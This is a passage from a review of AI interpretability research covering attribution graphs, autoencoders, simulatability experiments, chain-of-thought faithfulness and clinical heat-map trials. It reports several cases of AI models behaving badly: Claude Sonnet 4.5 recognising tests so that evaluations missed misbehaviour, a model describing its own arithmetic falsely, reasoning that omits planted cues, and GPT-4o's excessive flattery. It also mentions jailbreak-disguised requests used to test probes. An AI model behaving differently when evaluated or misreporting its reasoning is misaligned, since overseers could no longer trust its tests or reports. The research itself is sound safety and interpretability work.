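The researchers also tried the method on medical questions. In one, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which one other symptom to check for, the model answered visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active, mainly because of the pregnancy and secondarily because of the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders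 were active too. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder trouble.

A doctor could understand that account and might find it useful. Another case was much less clear. A 45-year-old man was tired, short of breath and had swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good question for telling heart failure from acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart). The swelling and breathlessness activated the heart-failure features as expected, but hardly any of the listed symptoms activated the features for acute coronary syndrome. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. These were textbook cases, and the team warned against taking them as a reason to trust a model's medical answers without a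 human expert.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes chosen from that quarter, and the team says even these accounts capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the remainder comes from the transcoder's errors. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active features per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model without any corrections, and it chose the same next token as the original half the time. The test was harder than ordinary text because they had left out tokens that the original got wrong or was very sure of, but even so, the replacement was only a rough approximation of the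 original.

The corrections restore the right output without explaining it. A correction appears in the graph as an error node, which affects later features but has no arrows leading into it, so tracing stops there. In one test, the model refused a request, written with scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes in the graph for the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't tell how the model had recognised the request.

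The method does not explain attention, because it copies the model's attention patterns without showing how they were computed. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for words that come after "(b)", but it did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. With further investigation, the team found three features that seem to mark the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but could only partly explain how the model uses them.

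The graphs also predicted nearby effects more accurately than distant ones. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original responded similarly, but the differences grew with each further layer.

### How the model adds, and how it says it adds

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route is approximate and produces something like "the sum is near 92". The other deals only with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that the researchers compare to an entry in a lookup table, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, these results give 95.

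When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. This fits the account, because the approximate route was still working and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for "ends in 9", the model answered 91, although the same reasoning would give 92. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from either number.

The "6 plus 9" lookup feature was also active in text that wasn't an arithmetic question, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's predicted year changed to 1998. A person who had learned how the model adds could have predicted this change, which makes it one of the better pieces of evidence that these accounts apply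 beyond the prompts they came from.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for that conversation contained the same two routes as before and no sign of the school method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, but it developed its way of adding separately, because that produced right answers. Nothing in training required the two to agree. A person would have had to look inside the model to discover that its description was wrong.

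There may also be more than one good description of the method itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how language models represent numbers and found patterns consistent with the Clock algorithm from the modular-addition networks. Ameisen and colleagues think this description largely agrees with their own, with their features showing coarse and fine versions of the same method. They accept, however, that their description may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

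### Readable features in a network that has learned nothing

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random parameters, the same check that Sutter and colleagues had used on their mappings. The resulting features scored about as well on automated tests of readability as features from trained models.

A random network still passes along some information about which word it received, so a feature that responds to a single word can be easy to interpret even if training did not produce it. A long list of sensible-looking features therefore isn't evidence that anyone has found what a model learned. The Dallas experiment does not have this problem, because switching on a direction in a random network would not make it output the capital of California.

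### Google DeepMind's test

A second setback came from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether the features were useful for tasks people already wanted to do. They reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, they should help with at least one such task.

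The researchers tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. To make this harder, they put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained their detectors on some of these changes and tested them on others.

The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on disguises that were not in its training examples. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new disguises. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

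The team also trained a linear probe on the activations as the autoencoder had rebuilt them, and it too did worse than a probe on the original activations. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information about harmful intent, so the earlier result does not seem to be due only to comparing a method that learns from labels with one that doesn't. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find, or has one that the autoencoder missed.

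The features did help the researchers notice a flaw in their data. The harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and a detector could use these differences to tell them apart. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods without autoencoders can find such flaws about as well.

Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, but they expected the method to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. The best-performing probe flags harmful requests but doesn't show how the model distinguishes them from harmless ones.

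### Networks trained to be easier to read

Researchers use autoencoders to try to separate concepts that are mixed together in a trained network. A team at OpenAI has instead tried to prevent the mixing by training small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each unit is connected to only a few others.

The resulting circuits are much smaller. Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" had 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all, and it left out the feed-forward layers. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, the OpenAI team reports circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons, often simple enough for a person to work through in a day. The faithfulness test was also somewhat stricter. The team averaged everything outside the circuit over ordinary text instead of similar sentences, so the rest of the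 model could no longer supply the information that a name should come next.

Of all the methods here, this one comes closest to the kind of understanding people have of the pencil network. But it explains networks that researchers built for the purpose, so a hospital can't yet use it to find out what its existing conventional model is doing. Even in these networks, randomly chosen units outside the published circuits are generally much harder to interpret than the ones inside them. The team does not expect the approach to scale to the largest models by itself.

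### Activations turned into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct attempt at readability, developed at Anthropic. One copy of a language model reads a set of activations and writes a few paragraphs of text. A second copy reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the first copy when the second rebuilds them accurately.

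The finished versions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Text could achieve that score without being true or even in English. The researchers got readable text by training the first copy to write summaries and then penalising it for drifting too far from ordinary language.

The descriptions often contain false statements. If a passage mentions a royal dynasty, for instance, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring words. They advise reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

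The descriptions can be helpful when used this way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it produced any Russian. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found questions that had been translated into English and paired with answers still in the original language. These examples confirmed the explanation, and anyone could see the problem in them without trusting the method that had led the researchers there.

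The researchers also tested the descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse (and the carrots to cheese), converted both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had evidently captured part of what determined the rhyme, but not all of it.

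Šekrst and Geld criticized this method for identifying without explaining, and the criticism still applies. A natural language autoencoder produces readable text that people have to check, and their understanding comes from checking it. An attribution graph also needs checking, but it consists of specific claims about which features cause which others. A paragraph about the model's apparent concerns is easier to read than such a graph but harder to prove wrong.

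### Whether to aim for complete understanding

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article in the magazine AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should expect reverse-engineering to fail. They think language models are like the weather, which meteorologists can forecast well without following individual molecules because the useful patterns are at a higher level. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose parameters fill terabytes, to a paragraph. If someone could, they say, the model would be much bigger than necessary.

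This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression, and it has the same gap, which is that people rarely need a paragraph that covers the whole model. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds fits in a paragraph, although an account of the whole model wouldn't. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is stronger. A short account keeps the common pattern and drops the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A doctor who knew how a model usually recognised pre-eclampsia could be badly misled when it did something else for a particular patient.

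Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how a model with 70 billion parameters handled one task, and the parts they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity spread across many neurons, and adjust them to change a model's behaviour. They object to the search for small parts and not to full access, since their own approach also requires looking inside the model.

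Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so understanding them ought to be easier than understanding living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This is encouraging but a weak argument, because the methods of neuroscience failed to explain the microprocessor, which was also closed, deterministic and man-made. Potts is more persuasive in answering the charge that the research never leads to anything. He cites several cases where studying networks led to better designs, including a 2013 image classifier that was the best of its time.

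Potts says he has no success story to offer on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to diagnose or fix the problem. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on hostile testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

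Soon afterwards, researchers had a partial success with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests of the model had found no misbehaviour, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with that recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) uses this case to argue for a change of aim. Its lead author, Neel Nanda, had reverse-engineered the modular-addition network and by then ran the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and his colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that the useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding. They now choose a measurable task connected to a safety problem and use whatever method works best on it.

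They call their own work on autoencoders a methodological mistake. They spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, without knowing how small the error had to be for the features to be reliable. They learned more from tasks like detecting harmful requests.

Some researchers, including members of OpenAI's interpretability team, still want a complete account of how a model works. They compare partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which takes many attempts and can give the programmer a wrong picture. With a debugger, which shows the program's whole state, the programmer often sees at once that they had assumed something false. These researchers also argue that knowing why a safeguard works lets people judge when it will stop working, which they can't do from its past success alone. They concede that full understanding may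 be impossible.

Their aim is difficult mainly because no part of a network is safely isolated. To be sure of an answer about one circuit, a person has to know that nothing elsewhere overrides it, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small show that this is a practical problem. If she settles for an answer that is well supported but not certain, she is doing much what Nanda's team recommends, and the two camps then differ mostly over what to work on for the next ten years. The pragmatic approach also has a drawback for someone who wants to understand a model and not just adjust it. Researchers could change what Claude Sonnet 4.5 did by subtracting a direction, and measure the change, without knowing how the model recognises a test.

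In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat both approaches as viable, along with four others, such as studying how abilities develop during training. They write that it is not clear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the field's risks.

### When an AI system does the analysis

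A trained researcher can take an hour or two to trace one attributed answer, not counting the tests afterwards, and a model can produce millions of answers a day. Researchers therefore increasingly use AI systems to label features, propose explanations and run experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked such a system to find out what was wrong with a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The system found the underlying cause more often with natural language autoencoders than systems without them did. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that in future it might be enough for features to make sense to an AI system, whether or not they make sense to people, but so far they have found human labels generally more reliable than automated ones.

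Suppose an AI assistant can correctly answer any question about a model. Whether a person who uses it understands the model depends on what she can do without it. If the assistant tells her that Claude 3.5 Haiku finds Austin by way of Texas, she can predict for herself what will happen if someone replaces Texas with California, and then check her prediction. She understands the explanation even though the assistant found it, just as a student can understand a proof that someone else discovered. But if the explanation is too long for her to follow and she has to go back to the assistant for every new question, she is relying on an expert's word.

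People can reasonably rely on an expert when they have independent evidence that the expert is good. They could test an AI assistant, for instance, by planting faults in a model and seeing whether the assistant finds them. But the assistant is also a large language model whose workings nobody fully understands, and such a model can give a convincing but wrong explanation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it added two numbers by carrying the 1.

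## Experiments on whether people can predict a model's behaviour

If someone understands a model, she should be able to predict its behaviour. Experimenters check this with two tests, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input and the model's output for it, and predicts the output after a change to the input. For example, a forward test on the pencil network could have her predict its output for (1, 1). A counterfactual test could show her that this output is 0 and have her predict the output when x2 is switched off.

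Researchers call both tests measures of simulatability, although few of them test it in Lipton's sense of stepping through the calculation.

A score on either test means little by itself. If a model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable with 90% accuracy, someone who knows nothing about the model but always judges the reviews correctly will predict its output 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by using equal numbers of cases the model got right and wrong, so that always giving the true answer scored only 50%. They also measured how well people predicted after seeing examples without explanations, because people learn something from examples alone. Only an improvement on that baseline can count in favour of an explanation. They tested people on different cases from the ones explained, because a LIME explanation usually comes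 with the model's predicted probability, which gives away the answer.

### Running small models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability in something close to Lipton's sense. They recruited 1,000 people online to run three kinds of model on made-up data: decision trees, logistic regressions (which add up weighted inputs and convert the total into a probability) and neural networks with three units to a layer. Participants followed the tree as a diagram. For the other two, they filled in blanks for each multiplication and sum, with one page per layer of the network. Participants then predicted the model's output if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it.

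| Model | Correct when running the model | Correct about the changed input |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 of 930 (77%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 of 930 (64%) | 579 of 930 (62%) |
| Neural network | 556 of 930 (60%) | 499 of 930 (54%) |

Half the correct answers were yes and half were no, so guessing would get about 465 right. People were less accurate and took longer as the number of operations increased. That number depends on the input as well as the model. One of the team's example trees needs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another.

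Many of the mistakes in the first column may be slips in arithmetic. The second column is more relevant to understanding. After working through every calculation in a tiny network, people correctly predicted the effect of a small change only slightly more often than chance. The comparison between models is less clear, because a diagram is easier to use than pages of multiplication, whatever the model. More complexity doesn't always reduce accuracy. Slack and colleagues cite experiments by Lage and colleagues in which 900 people worked with sets of rules, and more complicated rules slowed people down but did not make them significantly less accurate.

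### A model that prices apartments

Predicting a model's behaviour is useful mainly if it helps people decide when to rely on the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether it does in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its prices. For ordinary apartments, every group's model gave the same prices, so any difference in behaviour between groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

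In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing the prices it would predict. Those who could see the eight-feature model's weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights.

Being better at predicting the model's prices did not help people use the model better. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted its prices. But those who saw the simple model's weights departed from its prices about as much as those who saw the eight-feature model as a black box.

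The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models priced it far too high because they added $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected the error less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth.

In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed it again. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people who saw the weights had too much to look at and didn't notice the bathrooms. They also suggest that people who had just guessed the model's high price may have stayed close to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because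 the difference also appeared in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step.

The researchers had designed the odd apartment by reading the weights and looking for a case the model would get wrong, so seeing the weights did reveal the mistake to people looking for one. It didn't help participants who were busy estimating a price, and the warning message helped them more.

### Whether explanations improve prediction

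The apartment models were simple enough to show in full. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of post hoc explanation for neural networks on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The explanations were LIME, a short rule, a similar known case (a prototype), a series of edits that would reverse the output, and a combination of all four. One network classified film reviews, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

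Without explanations, the students correctly predicted the review model's output 62.7% of the time and the income model's output 70.7% of the time. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on incomes but by only 1 point on reviews. Prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. Neither the other methods nor the combination clearly helped.

These estimates are typically uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also made ten comparisons in each of its main analyses, so chance could explain one or both of the positive results. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticise designs in which people predict first without explanations and then with them, because practice alone may improve the second round.

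One of the failures shows why a true explanation may not help. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The students had to predict its rating after several words changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". They had been given the rule that reviews containing "bittersweet" are usually positive, which didn't cover the edited review. The network rated the edited review as negative, and only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

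People may also fail to use information that an explanation contains. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a program that learned to predict a model's outputs from 16 examples. Its predictions were 94.2% accurate with LIME explanations and 82.3% accurate without them. Hase and Bansal's students reached 81.9% with the explanations and 70.7% without. The comparison is rough because the program, unlike the students, also received explanations for the cases it was predicting, but it suggests that a low score does not necessarily mean the explanation was useless.

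Colin and colleagues ran a larger experiment on saliency maps and similar heat maps of images. Of the 1,150 people they recruited, 723 passed their checks. Participants studied five images with heat maps and the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images without heat maps, and repeated this twice more. For comparison, some groups studied the images without heat maps, or with maps unrelated to the model that showed what tends to catch people's eyes.

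There were three tasks. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow. In the second, a network told apart leaves of two plant families that differ in ways a non-botanist is unlikely to notice. The third used two kinds of fox that a standard image classifier often confuses. Each score below is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps, so 1 means no benefit.

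| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

By the last session, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's output on images of huskies and wolves with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. Plain gradients did not clearly help with huskies and wolves but were among the best maps for leaves. None of the six methods tested helped with foxes.

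Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows which part of an image matters but not what about that part matters. If the map marks snow, a person can easily guess that the network is responding to snow. If it marks a fox's ears, the network might be responding to their width, their colour or how pointed they are. In support of this explanation, they found that the maps helped less when the marked regions looked alike in both classes.

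Faithfulness did not explain the differences. The researchers measured it in a common way, by removing the pixels a map marked as most important and checking how much the network's confidence dropped. Maps that scored well were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less. Six methods are too few to establish that more faithful maps are less useful, but a developer would have no reason to expect the map with the best faithfulness score to help users most.

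### When people think they have understood

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on how well they showed why the system had reached its output. The ratings did not predict whether a student would get the next counterfactual question right. The combined explanation was among the highest rated, though it had no clear effect on students' accuracy. In the first apartment experiment, too, people were slightly more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow it more closely.

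Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied what people wrongly infer from explanations. They showed 200 people explanations of a logistic regression or a decision tree. The four kinds of explanation were the model's structure, a plot of which inputs get which output, a list of each feature's importance, and a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the input that would produce the desired result. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and another about something that couldn't be determined from it.

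Suppose an applicant learns that she would get a loan if her income were $2,000 higher. Income could still be a minor factor in the model, because she may be just short of the cut-off. Someone who concludes that income matters most is inferring more than the explanation supports.

Participants made this kind of mistake most often with the feature lists and plots, which they found easiest to understand. Those who misread an explanation were also more confident than those who recognised its limits. The explanations were faithful and the models simple, so the mistakes cannot be attributed to false explanations or complex models. In a related error that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they understand a subject much more deeply than they do. Xuan and colleagues cite work by Chromik and colleagues in which people took explanations of single outputs as descriptions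 of the whole model.

People can also learn more than they realise. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who saw a display of a university admissions algorithm's inner workings answered questions about it more accurately, but did not feel that they understood it better. A developer who judged the display by user satisfaction would probably have dropped it.

### Language models that explain their own answers

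A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, which people can read without training. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether these explanations help people and other language models predict the model's answers. These judges saw the model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, with or without its explanation. They then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car.

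Explanations helped both people and machine judges predict the model's behaviour. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker machine judge and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted fairly well without explanations. It made little difference whether the model wrote its reasoning before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

The weaker judge's gain may be partly misleading. Without explanations, it was right on only 40.5% of one set of follow-up questions, worse than tossing a coin, probably because judges could decline to guess. If so, an explanation that only made a judge guess more often would still raise its score.

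Hong and Roth found a different pattern in a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), in which models answered questions about short passages. Reasoning written before the answer improved a machine judge's predictions by 18 to 24 points, but justifications written afterwards improved them by only 3 to 4. They then gave the judge one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers. Reasoning by Llama, one of the three models tested, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent reader's answers. Only the remaining 6 points or so could reflect something particular to Llama.

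This is a general problem with using language models as judges. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked such judges to predict how classifiers would label texts. The test used equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifier outputs, so always giving the right label would score 50%. But judges given only the task and the label names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets. To do that, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Apparently the same texts misled both the judges and the classifier.

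Adding explanations usually changed few predictions. In one test, where the labels were dentist, physician and surgeon, one explanation listed words such as "teeth" as evidence for dentist, while another listed words such as "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it. The judge averaged 71.2% with either. Explanations helped more on harder tasks, and Poché and colleagues don't claim that judges ignore them altogether. Replacing the labels with names like "Class 1" stopped judges from simply solving the task, but explanations then scored well for revealing what the names stood for, and the one that just stated the hidden label scored best.

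People can take the same shortcut and answer the question themselves. Hong and Roth told their human participants to predict the model's answer rather than give their own, but that instruction is hard to follow when the two answers usually agree.

### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text affects the answer, because the model processes it along with the question when it produces each later token. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59 could not have affected the sum, because the model wrote it after answering. Even reasoning written before the answer doesn't include the billions of operations that produce each word, and it may also leave out something that decided the answer.

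Researchers can plant a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, to test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. If removing the remark changes the answer, the remark had an influence, and faithful reasoning should mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models interpreted evidence selectively to reach conclusions that cues had suggested.

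Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used several such cues on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One set changed its answers to general-knowledge questions 35% of the time. A second language model read the reasoning and predicted what the first would answer without the cue. Hase and Potts counted the reasoning as faithful if the prediction was right, which they say was typically 80% of the time before any special training. If a cue changes 35% of answers, a judge who always assumes it had no effect will be right 65% of the time, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. The share also depends on which cues researchers choose, so it doesn't measure how often a model's reasoning differs from its computation in general.

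Hase and Potts then trained models to write reasoning that made such predictions easier. On planted cues, the judge's combined score for catching real influences and avoiding false alarms rose by 35 points. On more general follow-up questions, accuracy rose by only 2 points. They had picked general questions on which the judge and the model disagreed about the right answer, so the shortcut that Poché and colleagues describe was much less useful. The improvement also did not extend to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one.

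### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Unlike a researcher who has planted a cue, a user puzzled by an answer doesn't know what to look for. For *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues therefore collected examples of strange behaviour from ordinary conversations. In one, Google's Gemma 3 was asked about a short piece of code that picks a random whole number from 2 to 11, and it usually said the range was 2 to 9. An AI system tried various edits to the prompt and found that the names of the code's two settings, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. Gemma made it in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 when the settings were called "a" and "b".

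The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test three methods for reading a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. An AI system read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the methods improved its predictions. They sometimes supplied useful facts, but they misled it about as much. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they described one as causing the other only 0.6% of the time.

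These methods had helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a model to misbehave and an AI system looked for the cause. Naturally occurring behaviour seems harder to explain. Karvonen and colleagues let the system read activations but not change them or rerun the model, because rerunning it would have revealed the answer. The result therefore does not cover everything that full access allows.

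They also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of conversation and to planted cues. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. Explaining is the more valuable skill, because anyone with the model can test an edit, but an explanation might point to a cause that nobody had thought to test.

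### Good predictions with little insight, and the reverse

The later experiments cast doubt on Hase and Bansal's argument that a person who can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs understands why it produces its outputs. In Poché and colleagues' study, judges predicted classifiers' behaviour well when they knew only the task and the labels. A participant who had noticed only that wolves tend to appear in snow might also do well without learning anything about how the network detects snow. Counterfactual questions are harder to answer this way, but they test only the changes the experimenter thought of.

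Someone can also understand a model and predict it badly. Gemma got the range right 4 times in 30 with the misleading names, so a person who knows exactly why it usually gets the range wrong will still mispredict some individual answers. Some of Slack and colleagues' participants may have understood the method but multiplied incorrectly. Asking people for their reasons helps to tell these cases apart. Hong and Roth asked for written justifications, which supported their conclusion that explanations had helped people predict.

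Most of these experiments don't test what people can learn from full access. Participants saw a model's parameters only when the model was very small. Those who worked with larger networks saw a few outputs and explanations, often for a short time. Colin and colleagues' participants, for example, spent five to eight minutes on 15 training images. By comparison, Nanda and colleagues needed a long investigation to understand a network that does addition. Few participants were experts who could compare a model's explanation with their own knowledge of the subject, as a doctor can when the subject is a disease.

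## Trials of explanations with clinicians

A radiologist can compare a model's explanation with what she knows about the disease. If the model reports pneumonia but its heat map marks the patient's shoulder, she has a reason to doubt the result. This check works only if the heat map shows which parts of the image the model used, and some heat maps don't.

### Whether the maps depend on the network

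*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing a heat map by replacing the trained network's weights with random numbers and making the map again. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains what it learned should change. The paper's smallest example is the formula w1·x1 + w2·x2, for which a map based on gradients consists of the two weights. Changing the weights from 3 and 1 to 0 and 5 moves the emphasis from x1 to x2.

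*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, do not depend on the network's parameters or its training data. Such a map can still look sensible, because if it mostly traces outlines, it will show ribs and lungs on a chest X-ray whatever the network has learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that maps from methods that leave the gradients unmodified do change when the network's weights are randomized.

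The methods that failed the test may be better than their results suggest. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version of the test with pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed that version, so the result depends partly on the images. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong region.

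In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven kinds of heat map with radiologists' markings of disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located disease less accurately than a radiologist did, especially when the diseased area was small or had a complicated shape.

When a heat map highlights something a radiologist would ignore, the map may misrepresent the network, or the network may actually rely on that feature. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* describes heat maps for suspicious breast lesions that were brightest along the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue. The radiologists looked mainly at the lesion itself and found the maps unintuitive, but the maps were faithful if the network was using the border.

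### Heat maps and diagnoses

Before testing whether heat maps helped clinicians, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues compared 16 methods of producing them and picked SmoothGrad as the most faithful to their network, which graded brain tumours from MRI scans. In a Canadian trial in 2021 and 2022, they asked 35 neurosurgeons and trainees to read 25 scans each and decide whether the tumour was a glioblastoma or a less aggressive glioma. Participants gave their own answer for each scan, and could revise it after seeing the network's answer and again after seeing the heat map.

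Average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the software's answer and 88.5% with the heat map added. The last increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). The software alone was right on 88% of the scans.

After seeing the software's answer, participants changed 44 of 759 decisions, 36 of them for the better. After seeing the map, they changed 13, nine for the better and four for the worse, a net gain of five correct answers. Participants said the map showed where to look but not why the place mattered. Colin and colleagues had suggested the same reason why heat maps failed to help people tell two kinds of fox apart.

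A heat map might still protect clinicians against a faulty model. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heat maps for these models marked regions unrelated to the disease, so a clinician who studied them could have noticed that something was wrong.

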